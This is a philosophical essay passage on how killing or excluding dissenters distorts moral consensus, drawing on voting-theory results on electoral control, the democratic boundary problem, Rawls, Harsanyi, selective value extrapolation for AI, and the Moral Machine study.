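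The tyrant makes Ballantyne's problem worse. When possible philosophers become dentists or die of disease, we usually have no idea which side their arguments would have helped, but if a tyrant kills the defenders of B, we know the missing arguments would mostly have been for B. The books that survivors write afterwards may contain every good argument for A and hardly any of the replies. A reader who follows Kelly's advice to ignore how many people hold each view and weigh only the arguments would then be weighing a biased selection.

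### Deferring to a moral consensus

If ethical truth doesn't depend on opinion, killing dissenters destroys evidence about what is right without changing what is right. Someone who defers to moral consensus therefore has to ask how people came to agree as well as how many agree. If a regime killed the opponents of a view, she should estimate how many there were, look for what they wrote, and include their opinions when she weighs the evidence. She should do this because their judgements may help her find the truth, whether or not the dead have a right to a say.

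A researcher can recover evidence of dissent more easily when a regime has only denied its opponents a vote, because she can still ask them what they think and why. After a massacre, she may have only letters, banned books and the memories of people who were afraid to speak. If she can't tell how many people dissented, she should give the survivors' agreement very little weight.

This is awkward for someone who defers to others because she doesn't trust her own moral judgement. To decide whether a consensus is good evidence, she has to judge which dissenters were well informed and whether the survivors had an interest in the outcome. If the regime has also burned the records, she will have to think for herself about the debtors in the mines.

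## What voting theory proves about deleting voters

Voting theorists use the term "control by deleting voters" for the problem of making a particular option win by removing as few voters as possible. In the poisoned village, working out whom to kill took only a little arithmetic because there were just two options. With more options, it can be a hard mathematical problem. A tyrant who wants everyone to agree doesn't face this problem, because he only has to find the dissenters.

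### Choosing whom to remove

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave the problem its standard form in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1987). The chair of an election knows how every voter ranks the options and that they will all vote sincerely. The problem is to decide whether he can make his favoured option, which would otherwise lose, the only winner by removing at most *k* voters. Real chairs rarely know this much, but if the problem is hard for a chair who knows all this, it is no easier for one who knows less.

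The number of voters who must be removed to change the winner depends on the voting rule. Under plurality rule, each voter's favourite gets one vote and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose that A has 28 votes, B has 38 and C has 34. To make A win, the chair must remove 11 supporters of B and 7 supporters of C, which leaves both rivals with 27. All 18 removals are needed because each one takes a vote from only one rival.

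A Condorcet rule elects any option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Each voter affects every one of these contests. If a voter ranks B above A and A above C, removing her helps A against B but hurts A against C. The effects of removing several voters can partly cancel and partly reinforce each other. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that deciding whether the chair can make A win by removing a limited number of voters is NP-complete. Every known method for solving such a problem can, in some cases, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the election.

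In *Anyone but Him* (2005), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe added approval voting, in which voters say yes or no to each option and the option with the most yeses wins. They also asked how hard it is to stop an option from winning.

| Voting rule | Removing voters to make an option win | Removing voters to stop an option from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Condorcet | Hard in the worst case | Easy |
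| Approval | Hard in the worst case | Easy |

Stopping an option from winning is easier because only one rival has to catch up with it. Suppose A beats B by 30 votes, C by 18 and D by 6. If the chair removes six people who prefer A to D, A and D tie, and A no longer beats every other option. The chair can ignore B and C. So a regime that wants to end a society's ban on forced labour, and doesn't mind which of several other codes replaces it, has an easy calculation under all three rules.

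### Why the difficulty protects few people

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Bartholdi and colleagues say that they can't show a typical election is hard to control, partly because nobody knows what a typical election is.

The difficulty also depends on having many options. If 100 villagers rank three options, there are six possible rankings, and a killer only has to decide how many people with each ranking to kill. That leaves at most about 30 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Many ethical votes, such as a referendum on capital punishment, offer only two options.

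For larger problems, the killer could use standard optimisation software. *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) puts the problem of deleting voters into a form that such software accepts. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) deals with parliamentary elections and gives each deletion a price and the manipulator a budget. This model fits a killer who can reach some opponents more easily than others.

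A killer may not need an exact answer either. According to *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025), known approximation methods work for deleting voters under approval voting. These methods may delete more voters than necessary, but only up to a guaranteed limit. A killer who doesn't care about the number of deaths can kill everyone who doesn't rank his option first. So the difficulty of the calculation may lead him to kill more people rather than stop him from changing the result.

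Much of the difficulty also disappears when opinions lie on a line, as Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, showed. Opinions are single-peaked if we can put the options in an order such that every voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Under approval voting, each voter then approves of an unbroken stretch of options, and there is a fast method for making an option P win:

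1. The chair never removes anyone who approves of P. Everyone else approves only of options to the left of P or only of options to its right.
2. He moves right from P until he reaches a rival with at least as many approvals as P.
3. He removes just enough of that rival's supporters to put P ahead, starting with those whose approval stretches furthest to the right, because removing them also hurts rivals further out.
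4. He repeats this for the remaining rivals on the right, and then does the same on the left.

For example, suppose P has 40 approvals, its neighbour Q has 43 and the next option, R, has 42. The chair has to remove four people who approve of Q. If he chooses people who approve of both Q and R, R falls to 38 and he has finished. If he chooses people who approve only of Q, he still has to remove three supporters of R.

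Condorcet rules are also easy to control when opinions lie on a line. Suppose that 35 of 100 villagers want to ban meat and fish, 25 want to ban only meat, and 40 want to ban neither. Banning only meat wins, because it beats a full ban by 65 to 35 and no ban by 60 to 40. Someone who wants "no ban" to win has to kill 21 of the other 60 villagers, as in the original village, and it doesn't matter which 21.

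Faliszewski and colleagues call single-peaked preferences a widely studied but "extreme" model, since many issues have several dimensions and some people vote based on a different issue from everyone else. The model may come close to describing ethical views about a single practice, but it probably doesn't describe whole moral outlooks. Even for outlooks that don't fit on a line, the worst-case results don't show that an actual society would be hard to control.

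### When killing opponents backfires

If no survivor changes their mind, killing an opponent never hurts the killer's side when there are two options, but it can when there are three. Under instant runoff, also called the single transferable vote, voters rank the options. The rule eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice, and repeats this until one option is left.

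Suppose 8 villagers rank three options in the order A-B-C, 7 rank them B-C-A, 4 rank them C-A-B and 2 rank them C-B-A. C has the fewest first-place votes, 6, and is eliminated. Four of those votes go to A and two go to B, so A wins by 12 to 9. A supporter of A who wants to make the win more secure might kill some of the B-C-A voters, who rank A last.

| B-C-A voters killed | First places for A, B and C | Option that goes out | Final count |
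|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 7, 6 | C | A beats B 12–9 |
| 2 | 8, 5, 6 | B | C beats A 11–8 |
| 4 | 8, 3, 6 | B | C beats A 9–8 |
| 6 | 8, 1, 6 | B | A beats C 8–7 |

Killing two of them makes A lose. B now goes out before C, and the remaining B-C-A voters move to C, which has more support against A than B had. The killer has to kill six before A is winning again. (After one death B and C tie for last place, and after five A and C tie in the final count.)

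The victims preferred C to A, so their deaths produced a result they would have liked better. Two of them could have got the same result by not voting. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams called this the no-show paradox.

It can also happen when opinions lie on a line. Suppose the 100 villagers use instant runoff, and 40 want no ban, 25 want a meat ban and 35 want a full ban. The meat ban is eliminated first. If 15 of its supporters move to "no ban" and 10 to the full ban, "no ban" wins by 55 to 45. Now suppose somebody kills 11 of the people who want a full ban. That option has only 24 votes left, so it is eliminated first. Its supporters move to the meat ban, which wins by 49 to 40, and the village gets a stricter law than it would have had without the killings.

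Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, finds that when preferences lie along a line, voters at its ends are particularly likely to cause the paradox by staying away, and that the paradox becomes more common as the number of options grows. In 100,000 trials, one simulation placed five options at random on a line and checked for one way the paradox can arise. About 5.2 per cent of trials had the necessary starting result, and about 19 per cent of those met conditions that guarantee the paradox, which is roughly 1 per cent of all trials, not counting the other ways it can arise.

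Condorcet rules don't have this problem when the options lie on a line. Some option then always wins or ties every head-to-head contest, so the rule never has to resolve a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Mohsin shows that if A wins and some people who prefer B to A don't vote, A's lead over B grows, so B can't become the winner.

### Condorcet rules and the no-show paradox

When opinions don't lie on a line, Condorcet rules can produce the paradox too. A rule satisfies "participation" if nobody ever gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. This property is attractive for voters, but it also helps a killer, who can kill people who rank the current winner last without risk of dislodging it. If a victim's death changed the winner, the victim would have preferred the new one, and so would have got a worse result by voting than by staying away.

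Plurality and all other scoring rules satisfy participation. These rules give each option points based on its place in a voter's ranking. A voter gives an option at least as many points as any option she ranks below it, so removing her can't help an option she prefers to the winner overtake it.

Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that a Condorcet rule can satisfy participation if there are at most three options, but not if there are at least four options and at least 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the 25 to 12 and showed that it can't be lowered further. They used a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. For four options and up to 11 voters, the program found a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation, written as a table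 with 1,204,215 entries.

With 12 voters, no Condorcet rule satisfies participation, and the program's proof is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose such a rule did exist. Ten people vote: two rank the options A-B-D-C, three B-D-C-A, three C-A-B-D and two D-C-A-B. If we swap the names A and D, and also B and C, we get the same ten rankings. So we only need to consider the case in which A or B wins, because the same argument with the names swapped covers C and D.

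1. Add two A-B-C-D voters. Voting can't give them a worse result, so A or B still wins.
2. Suppose that A wins among these 12. Remove two B-D-C-A voters, who rank A last, and add an A-C-D-B voter, who ranks it first. Neither change can dislodge A. But C now beats every other option by 6 to 5, so a Condorcet rule must elect C. Therefore B must have won among the 12.
3. Go back to the 12 and remove one D-C-A-B voter, who ranks B last. B still wins. Then remove two C-A-B-D voters, who rank B and D below the other options. The winner must now be B or D.
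4. If it is B, add two B-A-D-C voters. B should still win, but A now beats every other option.
5. If it is D, remove one A-B-C-D voter and add three D-C-B-A voters. D should still win, but B now beats every other option.

Every possibility leads to a contradiction. The proof both adds and removes people, whereas a killer only removes them. Brandt and colleagues also have a version that only removes people. It covers rules that can declare several winners, assumes that voters judge a tie by the option they like least in it, and needs 14 voters.

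This gives potential victims very little protection. The theorem shows that any Condorcet rule has some election in which a voter does better by staying away, but not that such elections are common. If the winner beats every other option head-to-head, killing people who rank it last only increases its majorities. Killing these opponents can therefore make the winner lose only when it doesn't beat every other option.

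Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves a related result about a weaker property called negative involvement. It requires only that an option that is winning still wins if we remove someone who ranks it last. Instant runoff fails this test, as the killing of the two B-C-A voters shows. Holliday proves that no Condorcet rule can have this property if it also meets two other conditions:

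- It never elects an option that would lose a straight vote against every other option.
- Adding some fixed number of voters is always enough to break a tie in favour of any of the tied options.

So a Condorcet rule under which killing the winner's opponents never backfires must violate one of these conditions. The risk that killing will backfire is little reason to choose a rule, because the uncertainty that might deter a murderer also affects honest people deciding whether to vote.

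### When victims and survivors would have agreed

Another way to study a killing is to treat the victims and the survivors as two groups that vote separately. In the 1970s John Smith and H. Peyton Young studied a property of voting rules called consistency, or reinforcement. A rule has this property if, whenever two separate groups would each choose the same option, they would also choose it when voting together. Smith and Young both found that, given some conditions of fairness and continuity, only scoring rules are consistent.

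Under a consistent rule, if killing a group of people changes the winner from A to C, that group would not have chosen C by itself. Under instant runoff, the group might have chosen C too. In the earlier example, 19 people remain after two deaths, and they choose C. Suppose 13 more people join them, of whom six rank the options B-C-A, four C-A-B and three A-C-B. Voting alone, these 13 also choose C, because A is eliminated first and C then beats B by 7 to 6. But when all 32 vote together, A and B have 11 first places each and C has only 10. C is eliminated and A beats B by 19 to 13, so killing the 13 would change the winner from A to C.

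Young observed that Condorcet rules also violate consistency. Bartholdi and colleagues call Condorcet voting consistent, but their version elects nobody when no option beats all the others. Their version is consistent because an option that beats every other option in two separate groups also beats them in the combined group. Violations arise when a rule must also pick a winner from a cycle.

### Means and medians

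Some ethical questions, such as how much weight to give an animal's suffering compared with a human's, call for a number instead of a choice between options. Suppose each person answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the society adopts either the mean answer or the median, which is the middle answer in numerical order.

If *n* people have a mean answer of *μ* and someone kills *k* of them whose own mean is *v*, the new mean is

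*μ* − *k*(*v* − *μ*)/(*n* − *k*).

Killing the people with the most extreme answers therefore moves the mean furthest. The median, however, moves down *k*/2 places in the order when *k* people above it are killed, whichever of them the killer chooses. How far it moves on the scale depends on how spread out the answers near the middle are.

| Population | People killed | Mean before and after | Median before and after |
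|---|---|---|---|
| 101 people, one at each whole number from 0 to 100 | The 20 highest | 50, 40 | 50, 40 |
| The same 101 people | The 20 just above the median | 50, 47.4 | 50, 40 |
| 45 people at 10 and 55 at 90 | 11 of those at 90 | 54, 49.6 | 90, 10 |
| 90 people at 20 and 10 at 100 | The 10 at 100 | 28, 20 | 20, 20 |

Killing a small group of extremists hardly changes the median, so using the median protects them. With a mean, killing an extremist changes the result more than killing a moderate does. But the median is much easier to change in a society with two camps of similar size, where 11 deaths can move it from one camp to the other. A killer who wants to lower the median can also choose whichever people above it are easiest to reach. Killing people whose answers are above the mean or median cannot raise that measure.

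Theorists often recommend the median for single-peaked opinions because, in many settings, nobody can get a better result by lying about their view. When a referee asked whether societies with such opinions should simply use the median, Faliszewski and colleagues replied that real societies usually can't change their voting rule when they suspect that opinions are single-peaked, and that a rule that gives no reason to lie may still be open to control. For example, opponents of the camp of 55 have a reason to kill 11 of its members, even though the camp has no reason to lie about its answer of 90.

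### The electorate that the theorems start from

All these results describe what happens when somebody changes a given set of voters. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) defines control as a class of "attacks on elections" by someone who oversees them. The mathematics doesn't assume that the original electorate was the right one, although the word "attacks" implies it. A registrar who removes 21 names because those people never lived in the village changes the result just as the poisoner did. A theorist who started from the corrected roll would describe putting the 21 names back as control by adding voters.

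The theory doesn't distinguish between ways of removing people either. Faliszewski and colleagues give the example of spreading rumours that the police will arrest people with outstanding warrants if they try to vote. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when some discontented students are away.

The participation and consistency criteria compare the result with and without certain people, but they can't show whether those people had a right to vote. The village has to settle that before the count.

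## Leaving people out because of their values

Whoever draws up an electorate can leave out people with rival views from the start, which has the same effect on the result as killing them later. Nobody dies, and the reasons for leaving people out can sound good. For example, few people would want a serial killer to help decide what a powerful machine should value.

### Psychopaths, children, animals and copies

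Baum considers several groups that the designer of an AI might leave out, including psychopaths and other very bad people, who might, for example, teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously. Some democracies already take the vote away from convicted criminals, and a designer could similarly treat psychopaths as unfit, but she would first have to decide who counts as one. Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness, which traces how much ideas about mental illness have changed, and warns that today's ideas may be wrong too. American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a designer who relied on the psychiatrists of 1970 would have left out many of the people with the most reason to object to the sexual morality of the time.

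Elections leave out children because of their immaturity, not their opinions. But about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people. An age limit can therefore change the aggregate view even if nobody intends that. Suppose 40 of a village's 75 adults oppose same-sex marriage, and 18 of its 25 children support it. The adults reject it by 40 to 35, but the whole village would accept it by 53 to 47. Baum thinks leaving out children may not matter much as long as their parents have standing. That is plausible for schools and medicine, where parents want what is good for their children, but on same-sex marriage the parents would be voting for their own view.

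Animals raise a different problem. Baum expects robots to take over much of the work on factory farms. Robots that learn their values only from people may continue the violence, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. If the robots also learn from the animals, they may treat them better or even set them free. But animals can't state their values, so somebody has to interpret their behaviour or speak for them, and whoever does so gains influence. If one of the village's vegetarians could cast votes for 50 pigs, her side would win by 90 to 60. Her opponents would say that she had added voters, while she would say that the pigs had a stake in the vote all along.

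AI systems might also deserve standing one day, but they are as easy to copy as Dr. Evil's scans, so admitting them could give them control. Baum says that disenfranchising them merely for that reason would arguably be unjust, like apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison is weakest for copies made to win a vote, since nobody created South Africa's black majority for that purpose. Baum also mentions Roman Yampolskiy's view that we should not build machines that deserve standing at all. This would avoid the dilemma, but we would lose whatever good such machines might do.

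### Consulting only Nobel prizewinners

The LessWrong post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes that the AI extrapolate the wishes of only a small, distinguished group. It suggests living Nobel prizewinners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. The main reason is safety. Yudkowsky admits that humanity's extrapolated wishes might not be kind, and the post's author has more confidence in people who have dedicated their lives to science.

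There are also practical reasons to leave people out. Scanning seven billion brains might be too expensive, and many people would refuse. A small group of similar people would also have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would be more likely to find something they all want. The author regards disenfranchisement as "a drop in the ocean" next to the joy and suffering at stake, especially as the prizewinners might decide to consult everyone later.

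Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of plan. He wrote that programmers who build in their own test of wisdom and kindness are "taking over the world by proxy", and that we wouldn't want al-Qaeda's programmers to do the same. The post replies that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole, whereas the prizewinners would be better. This may well be right about the two groups, and an argument isn't bad just because fanatics can misuse it. But if the builders may leave out anyone whose values they consider cruel or fanatical, al-Qaeda's builders can follow that rule as sincerely as anyone else.

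The argument about safety also needs evidence that prizewinners are unusually kind. A commenter points out that they differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to supply anyway. Another worries about relying on people with similar backgrounds and "unusually large egos", and suggests a lottery. A lottery would answer the practical objection without anyone having to judge people's values. If one person in a hundred is cruel, a random sample of a thousand would contain about ten cruel people.

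In the discussion, wedrifid says that psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks in general" should have no influence on the AI. Someone answers that "your 'jerk' may be my best mate" and your fanatic may be my hero, then calls wedrifid a jerk to show where this leads. wedrifid replies that everybody would really prefer an AI that followed only their own wishes, and that they include other people to gain their cooperation, so the best allies are people with compatible goals. That may be a realistic account of how coalitions form, but it gives the people left out a reason to fight the coalition, and Yudkowsky wanted to give everyone equal weight to prevent such fights.

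wedrifid also points out that the people an AI consults may care about those it leaves out. But anyone left out then depends on their goodwill, as chimpanzees would under Yudkowsky's own plan.

If five of 100 villagers are cruel, leaving them out changes the result of a vote only when the others are almost evenly divided. If 55 villagers want to torture a prisoner, the other 45 can save him by removing 11 of the 55 from the voting roll, which gives them a majority of 45 to 44. They would be right to save him, because torture is wrong whatever the village thinks. But a ban on torture would protect him without taking away anyone's vote on roads and schools.

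People may also hide their values if they lose their vote for revealing them. One commenter imagines aliens who ask every human to name a moral spokesman for humanity, without talking to anyone else, and who then kill everyone who didn't vote for the winner. Several participants say they would vote for the Pope because he seems likely to win. Many of those votes would be guesses about other people's votes, so the result would reveal little about what anyone values, even before the aliens killed anyone. Exclusion is a milder threat, but it gives people the same kind of reason to lie. A brain scan that revealed their real values would prevent this, though the designers would still have to choose which values to reject.

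### Voting on who may vote

A society can't avoid these judgements by voting on who should have a vote, because the result can depend on who takes part. Suppose that 50 newcomers settle beside the village of 100. If only the villagers vote on whether to admit them, they refuse by 60 to 40. If the newcomers vote too, and all want to join, the combined group admits them by 90 to 60. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, so the results can't establish which one should decide. An earlier vote to choose between them would raise the same question.

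Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius explains in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that it arises in real disputes. An old-style Unionist in Northern Ireland might want the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone, to vote on a peace treaty. An Irish nationalist would regard either boundary as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be committed democrats. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a city votes on charging drivers to enter it and suburban commuters have no vote.

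Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering 1983 paper on the problem, concluded from this regress of earlier votes that democratic theory can't solve it. Robert Dahl came to a similar conclusion.

Arrhenius disagrees. He distinguishes democracy as a practical method from democracy as an ideal about how to share power fairly. If it is only a method, we should choose the electorate by whatever ideal the method serves, and we shouldn't expect the method to do this alone. If it is an ideal, we can work out by argument whom it includes. Whelan's regress begins only if we assume that an earlier vote must settle who is entitled to take part. He compares this with utilitarianism, whose defenders have never thought that the utilitarian principle should determine what well-being is.

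This answers Whelan's claim that the problem is logically insoluble. It leaves the villagers without a way to proceed if they disagree about the theory, and each side will probably favour one that suits it. Arrhenius acknowledges that reasonable people will disagree about who is affected in the relevant way. He suggests that everyone should ideally vote on that question, which is impossible in practice. The theory also has to justify the boundary to people who have had no say in it, so it should not be acceptable only to insiders.

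### Including everyone with something at stake

A popular answer to the boundary problem is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Arrhenius, who defends a version of this answer, gives an example in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004). The United States holds a referendum on where to test nuclear weapons. The fallout will kill Americans if the test takes place in Nevada and Mexicans if it takes place near the border. American voters choose the border. There is nothing undemocratic about this result if only citizens should vote, but if everyone with an interest at stake should have a say, the Mexicans who will die should have been included in the referendum.

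Robert Goodin is the best-known defender of this answer, in Goodin (2007), *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. We can't identify the people a decision affects by waiting to see what happens, because the result depends on who votes. If a rich country votes against sending money to a poor one, the decision also affects the poor country, which loses what it would have gained. An electorate also influences which proposals come up for a vote. Goodin therefore argues that we should include everyone whose interests a decision could affect, which means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

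David Miller treats this as an objection to the principle. He argues that either we must know the result before we can tell whom it affects, or we must include every human being. Arrhenius thinks we can instead compare the options actually under consideration. In his example, two groups face a choice between two policies.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

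The second policy leaves Y as it was, but Y still has 10 units at stake in the choice, while X has 5. So Y should have a say, and probably a larger one than X, whichever policy wins. People with nothing at stake in the choice don't need a vote on it. This rule works once the options are fixed, but it doesn't fully answer Goodin's worry about the agenda, because X could keep its power by never proposing a policy that would help outsiders.

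Arrhenius also says that people can have influence without having a vote. Robert Nozick objected that if four men propose to a woman, her decision affects all of them, yet the five of them shouldn't vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that the men may make their case and send flowers, but she has a veto.

Under a rival principle, the people who must obey a law should have a say in making it. This seems narrower, because Danes don't have to obey Swedish laws about nuclear power stations even if an accident at one near Copenhagen would harm them, but it also includes everybody on one natural reading of who is subject to a law. Goodin notes that a state's laws can apply to foreigners in other countries, and Arrhenius adds that people who have never visited South Africa would still face prosecution if they went there and broke its laws. Ludvig Beckman would include only people who have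 a legal duty and live within reach of the institutions that enforce it, which is closer to how most states decide who may vote.

Other writers reject both principles. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about what people do together, so we can give the vote only to beings that can act as agents, and many beings with interests can't. This would leave out Baum's cows, though people could still have duties towards them. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, says we should settle jointly who votes, where a decision applies and which issues the group may decide. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes a third principle, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties, and reports that it has less support than the other two. Of the three principles, this one could most easily justify leaving people out for their values, because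 a majority might say that dissenters don't really share its culture.

A principle based on interests seems safer because nobody can lose a stake in a decision by holding an unpopular opinion, but somebody still has to decide which interests count. Arrhenius says that if I am disgusted by the books you read, I should have no power over your reading, even if my disgust seriously damages my well-being. That sounds right for books, but it is harder to apply in the village. The 40 people who oppose eating animals aren't worse off in any ordinary way when their neighbours eat meat. If their distress counts as a "nosy" preference, the theorists' term for preferences like my disgust at your books, then only the 60 who want to eat meat have a stake, and they will vote 60 to 0 to allow it. The vegetarians can say that they are speaking for the animals, who have a great deal at stake. The village then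 has to decide whether harm to animals matters, which is the question the vote was meant to settle.

Arrhenius notes that people who value democracy because it finds the right answers would give the vote only to those who are more likely than not to be right. Since nobody has an independent way to check answers in ethics, a majority that is confident of its own view will tend to conclude that dissenters don't meet this standard.

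### Rawls's reasonable citizens

John Rawls openly draws such a boundary, and for good reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumes that free people will go on disagreeing about religion and ethics, and asks when a state may use force on all of them. He answers that the essentials of its constitution must be ones that all citizens can reasonably be expected to accept as free and equal people. A constitution that established Catholicism would fail, because a Protestant could reasonably reject it.

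Any constitution will have some opponents, including people who want to rule everybody else. Rawls therefore considers only what "reasonable" citizens could accept. These citizens offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to those terms if others do. They also accept that honest and intelligent people can disagree about the deepest questions, because the evidence is complicated and people's experiences differ. So they don't use the state to force their own answers on everyone.

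Unreasonable citizens lose less than they would under selective extrapolation. They keep their rights to vote and speak and their other basic rights, but they can't make a constitution illegitimate by rejecting it. Rawls says that a society must contain unreasonable doctrines "like war and disease" so that they don't overturn justice. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he would restrict an intolerant sect's freedom only if others had good reason to believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty were in danger.

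In *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998), David Estlund asks why this group should have such authority. On Rawls's view, political principles must be acceptable to all reasonable people. This requirement must itself be acceptable to them, and it is, since they agree that only reasonable objections count. But other groups could pass a similar test. Suppose all the supporters of the debtors' mines hold that a law is legitimate if and only if it is acceptable to everyone who supports the mines. Their rule also meets its own requirement, since every supporter accepts it and none of them thinks an outsider's objection matters.

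Estlund calls such groups "insular". There could be any number of them, each confirming its own authority as the electorates of 100 and 150 did. He concludes that defenders of Rawls must claim that their basic principle is true, not just that reasonable people accept it. Rawls had hoped to avoid such claims so that people with very different beliefs about moral truth could support the same constitution.

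Rawls's defenders can reply that reasonable citizens offer everyone the same basic rights they claim for themselves, including people whose objections they discount, whereas the mines' supporters offer the debtors nothing that the debtors could accept as equals. Jonathan Quong adds that the theory is meant to work out what citizens who accept freedom and equality can justify to one another, and need not persuade people who reject those ideals.

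This is a good reason to prefer the reasonable group, but it is a moral one, since it depends on the claim that people are owed terms they could accept as equals, which the mines' supporters deny. So Estlund seems to be right that Rawls has to assert at least one moral claim outright. That is a drawback of Rawls's theory, but an acceptable one, because every way of choosing a group relies on some such claim and this one is easier to defend than most.

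Rawls's test is also harder to manipulate by killing people than a vote is. The result depends on what reasonable people could accept, not on how many of them are alive, so shooting all the reasonable citizens wouldn't make the mines legitimate. Shooting the unreasonable ones wouldn't add legitimacy either, because their objections already carried no weight. A ruler could more easily cheat by calling his critics unreasonable. Under Rawls's definition, they can answer by pointing to the fair terms they have offered, but this helps only if someone other than the ruler decides who is right.

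### Harsanyi's antisocial preferences

The economist John Harsanyi counts everyone but excludes some of their preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defends a utilitarianism that gives equal weight to each person's preferences. Such a view can seem to favour cruelty. If ten villagers would each gain 3 units of satisfaction from tormenting a neighbour who would lose 20, the torment would raise total satisfaction by 10.

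Harsanyi therefore excludes preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In the example, only the victim's loss of 20 counts. A person with hostile feelings remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". The ten tormentors still count in full when the village distributes food or medicine. Their deaths would still lower the total, so the theory gives nobody a new reason to kill them.

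Ignoring only people's malicious preferences is better than leaving them out entirely, but it works less well when the villagers are combining ethical views. If 55 people want to torture a prisoner out of malice and the village ignores that preference, the vote is 45 to 0 against torture. The 55 keep their say on everything else, but the result on this question is the same as if they had lost their votes.

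Applying Harsanyi's list also takes a good deal of judgment. Resentment can be spite or a poor man's justified anger at a landlord who cheats him. Someone who wants the state to punish heretics may say that he is trying to save their souls. The village's meat eaters could describe the vegetarians as hostile to other people's pleasures. Ronald Dworkin suggested the simpler rule of leaving out "external" preferences, which are about what other people should have or do. This rule would remove nearly everything from a count of ethical views, because most of them are about how everyone should behave.

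Goodin defends filtering of this kind in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguishes filters on what goes into a collective decision, such as Harsanyi's rule, from filters on what comes out, such as a bill of rights. A bill of rights lets the 55 vote for torture but stops the village from carrying it out. Goodin thinks we sometimes need both kinds. He argues that we count people's preferences because we respect the people who have them, and that the same respect is a reason to leave out preferences for degrading others.

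Goodin's argument explains why the village should ignore sadism, which Harsanyi's talk of a divided personality doesn't quite do. It helps less with the man who wants to punish heretics, because he believes that punishing them shows them respect. For sincere moral views like his, a filter on results is usually better. The village can refuse to punish heretics while still counting his vote and listening to his reasons, and if the filter is mistaken, people who disagree with it can still say so.

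Goodin also thinks people filter some of their own preferences. Someone who speaks in a public debate has to give reasons that others might accept, and he may give up a demand that he can't defend to them. This avoids much of the charge of exclusion, because each person does the filtering himself. But it works only if the people his demand would harm can take part. If the debtors can't attend the debate about the mines, nobody has to explain to them why they should work there.

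### The Moral Machine

People can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. In the Moral Machine project, Edmond Awad and colleagues put driving dilemmas on a website, and millions of volunteers around the world chose, for example, whether a car should kill several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers to model each volunteer's values, then averaged these models into a single one that could in principle tell a car what to do. People who had no internet access or never came across the website weren't in the data, so their values had no influence on the final model.

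Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this kind of averaging does to a minority that is in the sample. They represent each person's values as an arrow of fixed length, so that two people who agree about everything have arrows pointing the same way. To keep the mathematics simple, everyone within a group has the same values. If *φ* is the angle between the two groups' arrows and the minority makes up a share *α* of the sample, the averaged arrow lies at an angle *β* from the majority's, where

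tan *β* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*).

The minority then gets its way in a fraction *β*/*φ* of the cases the groups disagree about. Feffer and colleagues show that this fraction is always smaller than the minority's share of the population, and that it shrinks as the groups' values move further apart.

| Angle between the groups | Cases they disagree about | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
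|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% | 2% |

Leaving people out therefore reduces their group's influence by more than it reduces the group's share of the sample. If a sample of 100 loses 25 of its 40 minority members, the minority's share falls by half, from 40 to 20 per cent. When the groups are 150° apart, the share of disputes the minority wins falls by about three quarters, from 26 to 6 per cent.

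These figures apply only if everyone answers honestly. If people exaggerate, the majority can always cancel out the minority's exaggeration and bring the average back to its own values. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. With a 40 per cent minority, such an outcome exists only if the angle is below about 138°. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't disappear when people within a group differ, as they do in real groups.

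Taking the median of each component of the arrows would remove an individual's reason to lie, but here the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Following the values of one person chosen at random would give a 40 per cent minority a 40 per cent chance of getting its way. Critics of this method say it leaves too much to chance, especially for momentous decisions. The method also can't correct for people missing from the sample. If 25 of the 40 people in the minority never visited the website, the minority's chance would be 20 per cent.

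## Electorates restricted by moral view or by date of residence

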